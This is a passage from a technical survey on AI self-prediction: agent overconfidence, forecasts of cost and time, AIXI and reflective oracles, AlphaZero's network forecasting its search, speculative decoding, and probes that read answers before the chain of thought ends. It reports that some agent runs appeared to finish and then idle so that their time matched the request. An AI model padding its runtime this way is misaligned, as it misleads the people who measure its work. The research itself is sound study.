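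Forecasts for longer tasks are no better. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied 100 programming tasks that require changes to several files. Before any attempt, a forecaster built on the same model as the programming agent predicted whether the agent would succeed. It could read the code but not run or change it. The AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks, and the 95% interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

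Gemini's forecasts of success averaged 99%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. An average that high means at most 2% of the forecasts were below 50%. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as predicting success, Gemini's predictions were right for at most 24% of the tasks, while always predicting failure would have been right for 78%.

More information didn't reliably improve the forecasts. Forecasters who saw the finished code ranked the tasks slightly worse than those who forecast in advance, although the difference could be due to chance. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, but it fell at least as much on tasks that Claude went on to solve. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that when forecasts are made during a task, a score that pools all the steps of all the tasks mixes real foresight with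 differences in task difficulty and in the agent's progress.

*Blind Spots* (2026) compared how well a larger model and smaller ones forecast their own success on tasks in a computer terminal, given only the task description. The average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points, because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success rates fell.

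Studies disagree about how much untrained models know in advance. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) found essentially no correlation between these models' stated confidence and their accuracy, and *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found a poor correlation between average confidence and average performance. A survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes the findings on calibration as mixed and dependent on the task. Barkan and colleagues report somewhat better results, but for different models and only on programming tasks.

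Training improves these forecasts, as it did in 2022. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* reports substantial improvements for all ten models it tested, on five datasets. On questions close to the training data, the trained forecasts tracked accuracy. On more distant questions, they tracked how consistently the model gave the same answer. A forecast based on consistency will wrongly predict success when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

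### How many tokens and how many seconds?

A language model's computation grows with the number of tokens it reads and writes, so a forecast of its token use is also a forecast of its computation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use on 500 programming tasks. Before forecasting, the models could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but they could not attempt a solution.

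The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. A straight-line fit to these forecasts would explain only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Some of the remaining variation is random. Across four runs of the same task, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, so even an excellent forecaster couldn't predict a single run exactly.

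Bai and colleagues also measured how many tokens the forecasts used. Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many tokens for its forecast as for the task. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% and still reached a moderate correlation. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens for the forecast as for the task, and their forecasts were no better.

All eight models underestimated their token use, especially the tokens they read. One possible reason is that an agent sends its whole history back to the model in every round. If each of 50 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, the final transcript has 50,000 tokens, but the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 = 1,275,000. A forecast based only on the transcript's length would be too low by a factor of about 25.

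A forecast can also come after the work has started. *BAGEN* (2026) tells agents how many tokens they have used and asks for a range that covers the number they still need, or the answer "impossible" if they can't finish within the budget. *TokenCast* (2026) adapts Bai and colleagues' method to make similar forecasts during a run. These forecasts can stop a hopeless attempt, but only after the agent has used tokens on it.

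When models forecast seconds instead of tokens, their forecasts are often too high. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, tested this on 68 tasks, most of them short. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.35 between forecast and actual times. Two smaller models' forecasts tended to be too low and had no significant correlation with the actual times. The models' training text includes information about how long tasks take people, but the models have no way to measure their own speed. The same 200 tokens might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another.

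The models almost always predicted correctly which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer. On 26 pairs that Garikaparthi selected to be difficult, they did about as well as chance. In 11 of these pairs, the task that sounded harder was faster, and GPT-5 was right about only two. The sample is small, but the result suggests that GPT-5 bases its predictions of duration on how hard a task sounds.

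Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, found that newer models' forecasts, including those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, are still mostly too high on tasks ranging from exam questions to automated research. They note that this is the opposite of the planning fallacy.

The researchers also asked agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Fable in only 4%. When the request was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer on the same task, but Fable only about twice as long. This test measures control more than prediction. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that can wait can make any forecast of its running time come true, provided the forecast is at least as long as the work takes. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared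 to finish the task and then slept.

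## Ideal agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, the standard theoretical model of an ideal agent, has no accurate model of itself, even though it has unlimited computation.

### Why AIXI can't model itself

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that might be producing the percepts in response to its actions. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), which starts out larger for shorter programs and changes by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive. AIXI's overall prediction is the weighted average

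ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν

It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. This requires an enormous search. With two possible actions at each step and a horizon of 20 steps, there are about a million action sequences to compare, before counting the percepts that might come between actions.

AIXI's own actions are inputs to its hypotheses, so it doesn't predict them. To learn about itself in another way, such as by watching the computer it runs on, it would need a hypothesis that describes a world with AIXI in it. None of its hypotheses can describe AIXI exactly, though some may describe approximations to it. This is because every hypothesis is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its predictions, while AIXI is uncomputable because it averages over all programs, including ones that never finish.

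Limiting the agent's resources makes it computable but leaves a similar gap. Suppose the agent treats every program of up to l bits as a hypothesis and runs each for up to t steps. There are roughly 2^l such programs, so the agent takes about 2^l × t steps, while each hypothesis has only t. A hypothesis that describes the agent therefore has to predict it in about 1/2^l as many steps as the agent takes. That fraction is below 1% when l is 7 and about one in a million when l is 20.

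The gap rules out hypotheses that reproduce the agent's whole computation, but a short hypothesis can still be right about the agent most of the time. For example, "It will do what it did last time" takes very few steps to apply.

### Modelling the agent or predicting the result

The calculation with 2^l comes from Jessica Taylor, who co-invented the reflective oracles described below. She gave it in a discussion of the online post *World-models containing self-models*, which suggests that computable agents could learn about themselves without much difficulty.

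The post describes an agent that plans with a model of what each action does. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and ordinary actions earn 1 point each. On the first step, the agent can instead press a button that earns 5 points but forces it to do nothing for the other nine steps. Its model can be right about what every action does, including doing nothing, but leave out that the agent will have to do nothing after pressing the button. The agent therefore assumes it can still choose freely, expects 5 + 9 = 14 points, and presses the button. It gets 5 points instead of the 10 it could have earned with ordinary actions, and it makes the same mistake in every episode.

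The post's remedy is a second model that predicts the next state from the current state but not the agent's action. In this model's data, the agent always does nothing after pressing the button, so the model predicts no further points. The agent now compares 5 points with 10 and doesn't press the button.

Taylor objected that the second model learns to predict a result directly, without modeling the agent that produces it. The model therefore can't learn how a part of the agent's program affects the result until that part has run. For example, an agent programmed to stop working at its 1,000th episode could read this in its own code, but a model trained on the first 999 episodes would predict a normal episode next. The post's author replied that he had meant a model of the world that contained a model of the agent, and agreed that using one would require some way of handling logical uncertainty.

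Taylor's objection holds in unfamiliar situations. In familiar ones, a direct prediction can be accurate and take very little computation, as when a processor predicts its own branches from a table of past outcomes.

### Reflective oracles

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) looked for a way to let programs reason about other programs that are reasoning about them. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs and each has the other's source code. If each simulates the other, neither finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. No other method would let both predict each other's definite choice either, because whoever was about to lose would switch.

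In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program can't answer for itself. A reflective oracle receives a program M and a probability p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is below p, the oracle answers no.
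- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Random answers let the oracle handle programs that do the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose M asks whether it will output 1 with a probability above 0.8, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 0.8, the oracle would always answer yes and M would never output 1. If it were below 0.8, the oracle would always answer no and M would always output 1. The only consistent probability is 0.8, which the oracle achieves by answering yes 20% of the time. A logical inductor's price for the similar self-referring statement also ends up near 80 cents. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once.

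An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

and asks whether this is more than 0.5. The answer is no, so it takes action 0. The agent could easily have compared these two values itself, but the method still works when the values depend on other agents that are consulting the oracle about this one. In Matching Pennies, the two actions must have equal value for each player, so the probability is exactly 0.5, the oracle answers at random, and each player chooses heads half the time. In general, the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

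A program can also ask the oracle about its own later behaviour. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it can find a probability by questioning the oracle repeatedly, without running the program it is asking about. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions determine the probability to within about 0.001, even if that program would take a million steps to run.

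If a program might never halt, the oracle can split the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1 however it likes. For example, if M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts, the oracle can treat the probability of a 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. Its answers therefore don't reveal whether M halts.

An agent with a reflective oracle can be the same kind of program as its hypotheses, even when those hypotheses consult the oracle. It can then give positive weight to the true description of its situation, even if that description includes the agent itself. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents whose beliefs range over that class.

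### Self-AIXI

An AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle could model itself, but it would still plan by searching through its possible future actions. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues designed Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its future actions instead. They based the idea on game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which train a fast component to predict the results of their own slow search.

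Self-AIXI has the same average over environments, ξ, and a second average over policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history. The average is

ζ = Σ ω(π) × π

The weight ω(π) rises when policy π predicts the agent's latest action better than the average does. Self-AIXI therefore learns about itself from its past actions, much as an outside observer would.

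For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates how much reward to expect if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. That choice becomes part of the record, so ζ learns to predict slightly better behaviour, and the next choice builds on that forecast. With two actions, the agent compares two values at each step instead of searching for the best of a million sequences. Calculating each value exactly still requires averaging over every possible future, but a sample of futures can give an estimate. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

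Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected future reward converges to AIXI's as its history grows. They assume that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, which raises AIXI's problem again because that policy depends on ζ. Wyeth and colleagues show that this assumption holds for policies that use a reflective oracle.

The proof also assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it wouldn't fall much further short of the best possible reward after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases, but Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it for any combination of policies and environments.

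Catt and colleagues also tested a simplified, computable version in five small environments. It outperformed a comparable approximation of AIXI in three and matched it in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can replace some planning in practice, at least in simple settings.

### An agent that is part of what it predicts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so learning about its own policy doesn't change what it expects from anyone else. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine the two by making each of the agent's hypotheses a "universe" that produces both the percepts and the agent's own actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of AIXI, had already mentioned that the agent's actions could be treated as random variables in this way.

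The agent now has a reason to expect others to resemble it. If its own program is 1,000 bits long, a universe that also contains a copy of it takes slightly more than 1,000 bits to describe, because the description can use the same program twice. If the other agent is unrelated but has a program of the same length, the description takes about 2,000 bits. Shorter descriptions get more weight, so the agent gives more weight to universes whose other inhabitants think as it does. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such weights, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

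This changes what the agent does in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which it plays against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks the copy is 90% likely to make the same choice, it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the agent would defect, because its choice doesn't cause the copy's choice and defecting earns more whatever the copy does.

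The agent's predictions of percepts and of its own actions converge to the true probabilities if its hypotheses include the true universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a group of such agents approaches what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs about the universe, including itself. They use reflective oracles to construct a set of hypotheses that contains the true universe and every computable universe.

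The qualifier "subjective" matters because the predictions converge only along the history that actually occurs, so an agent can remain wrong about what would follow an action it never takes. Similarly, the agent in the five-and-ten problem never tested its belief that the $10 was worthless.

### Expecting a weaker agent to make the next move

An agent can also mispredict its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when someone turns a predictor of other agents into an agent. One way is to ask the predictor what a successful agent would do next and then take that action. The resulting policy can be bad even if the predictor is perfect on its training data.

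Their example is a card game with three moves, but a two-move version is enough. First, the player chooses a safe card or a risky one. After the safe card, the player wins half the time, whatever happens next. After the risky card, the player chooses one of four cards. One particular card always wins, and the other three always lose. The best plan is to choose the risky card and then the winning one, which succeeds every time.

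Suppose the predictor learns from players who choose at random. Half of them start with the risky card, and a quarter of those win. The other half start with the safe card, and half of those win. So for every winner who started with the risky card, there are two who started with the safe one. The predictor therefore correctly gives a probability of 1/3 that a winner started with the risky card.

But an agent that follows the predictor doesn't play like those random players. Every player who won after the risky card did so by choosing the winning card, so the agent would choose it too and always win. It still avoids the risky card, because the players in the data usually got the second move wrong. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch between predicted and actual play predictor-policy incoherence. It makes an agent too cautious about any plan that requires several good moves in a row.

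Training the predictor again on the agent's own games corrects the error gradually:

| Player | Starts with the risky card | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the original data | 50% | 37.5% |
| Agent that follows the predictor | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |
| After four rounds | 88.9% | 94.4% |

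Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with the risky card. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and their experiments with small neural networks on simple games agreed with the theory.

Retraining also corrects a related error they discuss, the auto-suggestive delusion. Suppose a predictor learns from an expert trader who has private information about whether a stock will rise. In the data, the expert always profits, whether buying or selling, so the predictor expects a profit from either action. It still expects a profit if it picks between them at random, as though its own choice were evidence of information it doesn't have. The trader's actions were evidence only because the trader had that information, whereas an agent playing against its copy can treat its own choice as evidence of the copy's because the same program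 produces both.

In the card game, the agent also has to choose the less likely move sometimes. If it always started with the card that most winners chose, it would play safe every time and learn nothing about the risky card from its own games. Self-AIXI can get stuck in a similar way when it plays the game repeatedly. If ζ predicts a random second move, Self-AIXI values the risky card at 25% and the safe one at 50%, so it keeps choosing the safe card and never sees itself make the good second move. It might escape if ζ generalised from the good choices Self-AIXI makes elsewhere, but that depends on the policies that ζ averages over. The assumption that the agent is sensible off-policy is meant to exclude such cases.

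Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions behind the original proof unjustified. They replace the one about avoided actions by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. In the card game, it would sometimes choose the risky card by chance, follow it with the winning card, and learn that it reliably does so. They prove that, given a grain of truth, Self-AIXI eventually gets within a small margin of the best possible reward. The margin can't shrink to zero while the agent keeps acting at random. Demski and Garrabrant suggested a similar remedy for the five-and-ten problem.

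Kim and Lee also designed an agent called AIQI, which has no model of the environment or of its own policy. It predicts how much reward it will receive over a fixed number of steps after each possible action, then usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Taylor criticised this kind of direct prediction, but it also leads to nearly the best possible reward if AIQI has a grain of truth and takes some random actions. The proof requires AIQI to learn from its own behaviour. If it learned from the random card players instead, it would predict the reward of an agent that plays like them and choose the safe card.

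### Consistency without a saving in computation

These results show that an agent can predict itself without contradiction, even when it uses the prediction to choose its actions, but not that it can do so with less computation than the choice itself takes. Ten questions to a reflective oracle are enough only because the oracle's own work doesn't count as steps. No program can replace the oracle, although Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations to it. The program can't determine how accurate its current approximation is, so an agent using it wouldn't know when to stop.

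Self-AIXI avoids searching for the best future actions, but forecasting its own actions takes a lot of computation. To calculate ζ exactly, it needs the probability that each policy in the average gives to the next action, and one of those policies is its own. If it runs its own policy to find that probability, it does all the thinking it was trying to forecast, along with the computation for every other policy.

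Learning can also take an extremely long time. Suppose AIQI has two actions, each reward counts 10% less than the one before, and we want its expected reward to come within 0.1 of the best possible on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and Lee's theorem then allows at most one random action in 1,000 steps, and their proof guarantees the result only once every predicted probability is within about 10^-129 of the true value. The agent may do well long before that, but the theorem doesn't give a time.

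Taylor noted that with a reflective oracle, a weak agent can see the exact probabilities of a much smarter agent's actions, and she knew of no reason to expect anything similar with limited computation. *World-models containing self-models* replied that an agent modelling itself only has to predict something as smart as itself. Taylor answered that the agent's hypotheses are still far smaller than the agent, by the factor of 2^l, and that the main unsolved problem was how to predict aspects of a large computation with little computing power.

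## Cheap forecasts inside trained neural networks

Engineers have partly solved Taylor's problem for particular systems by training neural networks. A neural network calculates its output in layers, each of which uses trained weights to turn one list of numbers, its input activations, into another. After training on many finished computations, a network can often predict how a new one will end. In some systems, the network is part of the machine whose result it predicts.

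### Predicting the result of a search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, contains a network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move rather than simply playing the one the network rates most probable. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation follows one line of play to a new position and evaluates that position with the network. The program then chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one.

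Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the network learns to predict this search:

1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations for every move.
2. It records the share of simulations that went to each move, and later who won the game.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those shares and its estimates are closer to the results.
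4. The improved network guides the searches in the next round of games.

A single use of the network therefore forecasts the result of a search that uses it about 1,600 times, and takes about 0.06% of the search's computation.

Silver and colleagues measured playing strength with Elo ratings, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. With search, at five seconds per move, the full program was rated 5,185. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, but it would almost never have beaten the full program.

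Part of the reason is that the searches the network learns to predict keep changing. A network that perfectly predicted the last round's searches would make the next round's searches stronger, so it would no longer predict them perfectly. As with Deep Blue, if search still improves a program's play, the network alone can't fully predict the program's moves.

Later work found similar gaps in chess. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared versions of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same basic design:

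| How the program chooses | Positions evaluated per move | AlphaZero's rating | Leela's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 1 | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Best estimate after each legal move | about 30 | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| Search with 400 simulations | about 400 | 2,470 | 2,858 |

Leela's forecast was 566 points weaker than the search when it used 0.25% of the search's compute, and using 30 times more compute narrowed that gap by only 126 points. But on chess puzzles, the version of Leela that used the least compute solved 88.6%, compared with 99.6% for the search.

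In Go, more search keeps improving play well beyond a few simulations. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the program KataGo is rated about 2,738 without search, 3,063 with 8 simulations per move and 4,500 with 512. Its strength rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations.

A larger network can predict a search better. Ruoss and colleagues trained separate networks to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would evaluate each move. The networks' ratings rose from 2,025 with 9 million weights to 2,299 with 270 million, but Stockfish was rated 2,711 at the setting that produced the training data. The networks are quick to use only because Stockfish had already computed the 15 billion evaluations in that data, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor.

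*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports that a network that models future moves internally beat a program with an explicit tree search by 542 rating points. That search was weak, since 100 simulations raised the underlying network's rating by 111 points in one of the paper's two comparisons and by only 2 in the other. Search depends on good evaluations of the positions it reaches, so a network that beats a search with poor evaluations may still be much weaker than a search with good ones.

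### When the network gets its own search wrong

Playing strength doesn't show which search results the network fails to predict. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 chess puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela's network favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. On these puzzles, the search used in training would have given the winning move an average of 93.1% of its simulations, so the final output mispredicted the search result.

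The network usually replaced a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but not in these. When they adjusted the activations to weaken that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

They also tested how well earlier layers forecast the final move by feeding each layer's activations straight into the part of the network that chooses moves. The resulting player had a rating of 1,117 after 12 of the 15 layers and 1,670 after 14, compared with 2,268 for the full network. The ranking of moves in the middle layers barely correlated with the final ranking. These results probably underestimate what those layers contain, because nobody had trained them for this use.

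When a network fails to predict the move a search would choose, its own move may still be good for a player without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that copying a search is a poor way to learn to play without one. A search may choose a move that wins only with a follow-up that a player without search might miss, and such a player also reaches different positions than a search does. They trained a version of Leela's network on the results of games it played without search. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A network trained only on puzzles improved more on puzzles but lost about 260 rating points in games.

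Even when the original network failed a puzzle, it ranked the right move second 71% of the time. A forecast limited to one move would be wrong in these cases, but a search that considers the top two moves would include the right one.

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the network's forecast to reduce its work by focusing on promising moves. In each simulation, the search chooses moves by their average result so far plus a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. If two moves have equal average results, and the network gives the first 50% and the second 5%, the search tries the first nine times before the second has an equal bonus.

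The network's forecast can also help bring about the result it predicts, because a search with few simulations may never try a move to which the network gives a low probability. Sandmann and colleagues found that, on puzzles Leela's network got wrong, the full program still found the correct move with enough search, but it needed more search than when they took the move probabilities from the network's second-to-last layer.

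A better network generally improves the whole program. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 rating points to Leela and helped it win tournaments against Stockfish. The new network also evaluates positions better, so its move forecasts can't account for the whole gain.

### Drafting text with some of the layers

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token normally takes a full pass through all of the model's layers. Self-speculative decoding uses some of those layers to forecast what the whole model would write:

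1. The model skips some of its layers and quickly drafts k tokens.
2. The full model processes all k drafted tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probabilities for the token at each position.
3. Starting from the first drafted token, the system keeps each one that passes a test against those probabilities. At the first failure, it discards that token and everything after it, and takes a replacement from the full model.
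4. If all k tokens pass, the full model supplies one more, since its pass has already calculated the probabilities for the next position.

The test preserves the full model's probabilities exactly. Suppose the full model would write "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, while the draft layers give 0.9 and 0.1. The system always keeps a drafted "no", but keeps a drafted "yes" with probability 7/9. It therefore keeps "yes" with probability 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.1, so the acceptance rate is 80%. In the remaining 20% of cases, it replaces the drafted "yes" with "no", which raises the total probability of "no" to 0.3.

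Each check produces at least one token. If every drafted token has the same chance a of passing, independently of the others, the first draft survives with probability a, the first two with probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per check is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.36. If drafting a token takes a quarter as long as a full pass, four drafts and a check take as long as two full passes. Ordinary decoding would produce two tokens in that time, so the speed-up is 3.36 / 2, or about 1.68. Other acceptance rates give:

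| Acceptance rate | Tokens per check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 3.36 | 1.68 |
| 90% | 4.10 | 2.05 |

At a 50% acceptance rate, the forecasts are far better than always guessing the most common token, but the system is slightly slower than one that makes no forecasts. Drafting time matters just as much. If a draft takes half as long as a full pass, an 80% acceptance rate makes the system only 1.12 times as fast as one without forecasts.

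Real text doesn't satisfy the independence assumption, because some passages are much easier to predict than others. Suppose every drafted token passes in half of the checks, and each has a 60% chance of passing in the other half. The average chance is still 80%, but the expected number of tokens is (5 + 2.31) / 2 = 3.65, so the speed-up is 1.83. The simple formula therefore underestimates the speed-up when easy tokens are clustered.

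Results also vary by task. LayerSkip, published by Meta researchers in 2024, trains a model so that its early layers predict its final output better. It reported speed-ups of up to 2.16 times for summarising news articles, 2.0 times for translating requests into a formal language and 1.82 times for writing code. CLaSp, published in 2025, needs no extra training and changes which layers it skips as it generates text. It reported speed-ups of 1.3 to 1.7 times. Acceptance rates can't be worked out from these speed-ups alone, because the speed-ups also depend on how many layers each method skips and how far ahead it drafts.

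These methods save time without saving computation. The check in the example processes five positions but produces only 3.36 tokens on average, so the full model does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as in ordinary decoding. The method is still faster because much of the time in a pass usually goes to loading the model's weights from memory, and the system can use each loaded weight for all five positions.

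The draft layers rely on frequent correction, as a processor's branch predictor does, so they forecast the next few tokens well but are poor at forecasting the whole text of a long deliberation.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning ends

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers have tried to predict the answer before that reasoning ends by training a probe, a small predictor that takes the larger model's activations as input. Predicting only the answer is a much smaller task than predicting all the text that leads to it.

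*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple probe to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. It records a layer's activations at the last token before the reasoning starts. It averages them separately for questions the model went on to answer yes and those it answered no, then subtracts the no average from the yes average. The result is a direction in activation space. The more closely a new question's activations point in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts a yes. The order of the options is random, so the probe can't succeed by predicting whether the model will choose option A or B.

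Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a similarly simple probe to predict whether a model would call an outside tool. The probe predicted this with very high confidence before the model answered, and in some cases before the model had written any reasoning.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked such forecasts throughout the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions with four options. A probe applied to a single token did little better than chance, so they used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines the tokens' activations into one forecast. They trained it on randomly chosen opening stretches of the reasoning so that it could make a forecast at any point.

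They compared the probe with two other methods. One interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. The other gives the text so far to a second language model, which reports the answer if the text has revealed one.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the answer was evident from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The model therefore seems to work out the answer to a hard question as it reasons, whereas it often has the answer to an easy one at the start. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step.

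A question's difficulty can depend on the model, and larger models' answers were easier to predict early. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, the probe quickly reached high accuracy on MMLU. For a version with 1.5 billion weights, its accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

In arithmetic, less of the answer seems to be readable at the start of the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their solutions to school mathematics problems and asked for the answer. On problems they eventually solved, the models gave the right answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. The answers were also numbers, so the models couldn't get a quarter of them right by guessing, as a model can on questions with four options.

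### Stopping early

A system can save computation by stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold. Boppana and colleagues found that for DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%. In both cases the model kept 97% of its original performance. Their summary reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, which suggests that the savings depend on the threshold and on how much accuracy loss is acceptable.

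These savings correspond to cost ratios of 32% and 50%, far above the 1% in the running example. The probe adds little computation, but the model has to generate the reasoning that the probe reads. Boppana and colleagues also had to collect thousands of complete responses to train the probe, though it worked on GPQA without training on those questions.

The "97% of performance" figure measures how often the probe gives the correct answer, not how often it predicts the answer the model would have reached.

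An example in *Reasoning Theater* shows how stopping early can go wrong. The model was given a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model's reasoning went through the options. At step 38, the difference between the two versions came up in the reasoning, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. A rule that stopped the model at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

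Changes of mind in the text can be a sign that a response is not consistently confident. Steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident MMLU responses and 4.5% in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether these steps came before or after changes in the probe's forecast.

### A decision, or the next word?

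A successful probe doesn't necessarily show that the model has made a decision. Just before a model writes "Paris", its activations must contain information that leads to the word "Paris", whether Paris is its final answer or a possibility it is about to reject.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these two explanations. They gave the model Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at its activations just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to mention with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for guessing. Another probe, which predicted the model's final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

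The probe could read the final answer reliably only when the model was about to write it. Its accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. A forecast made one token before the answer saves almost no computation.

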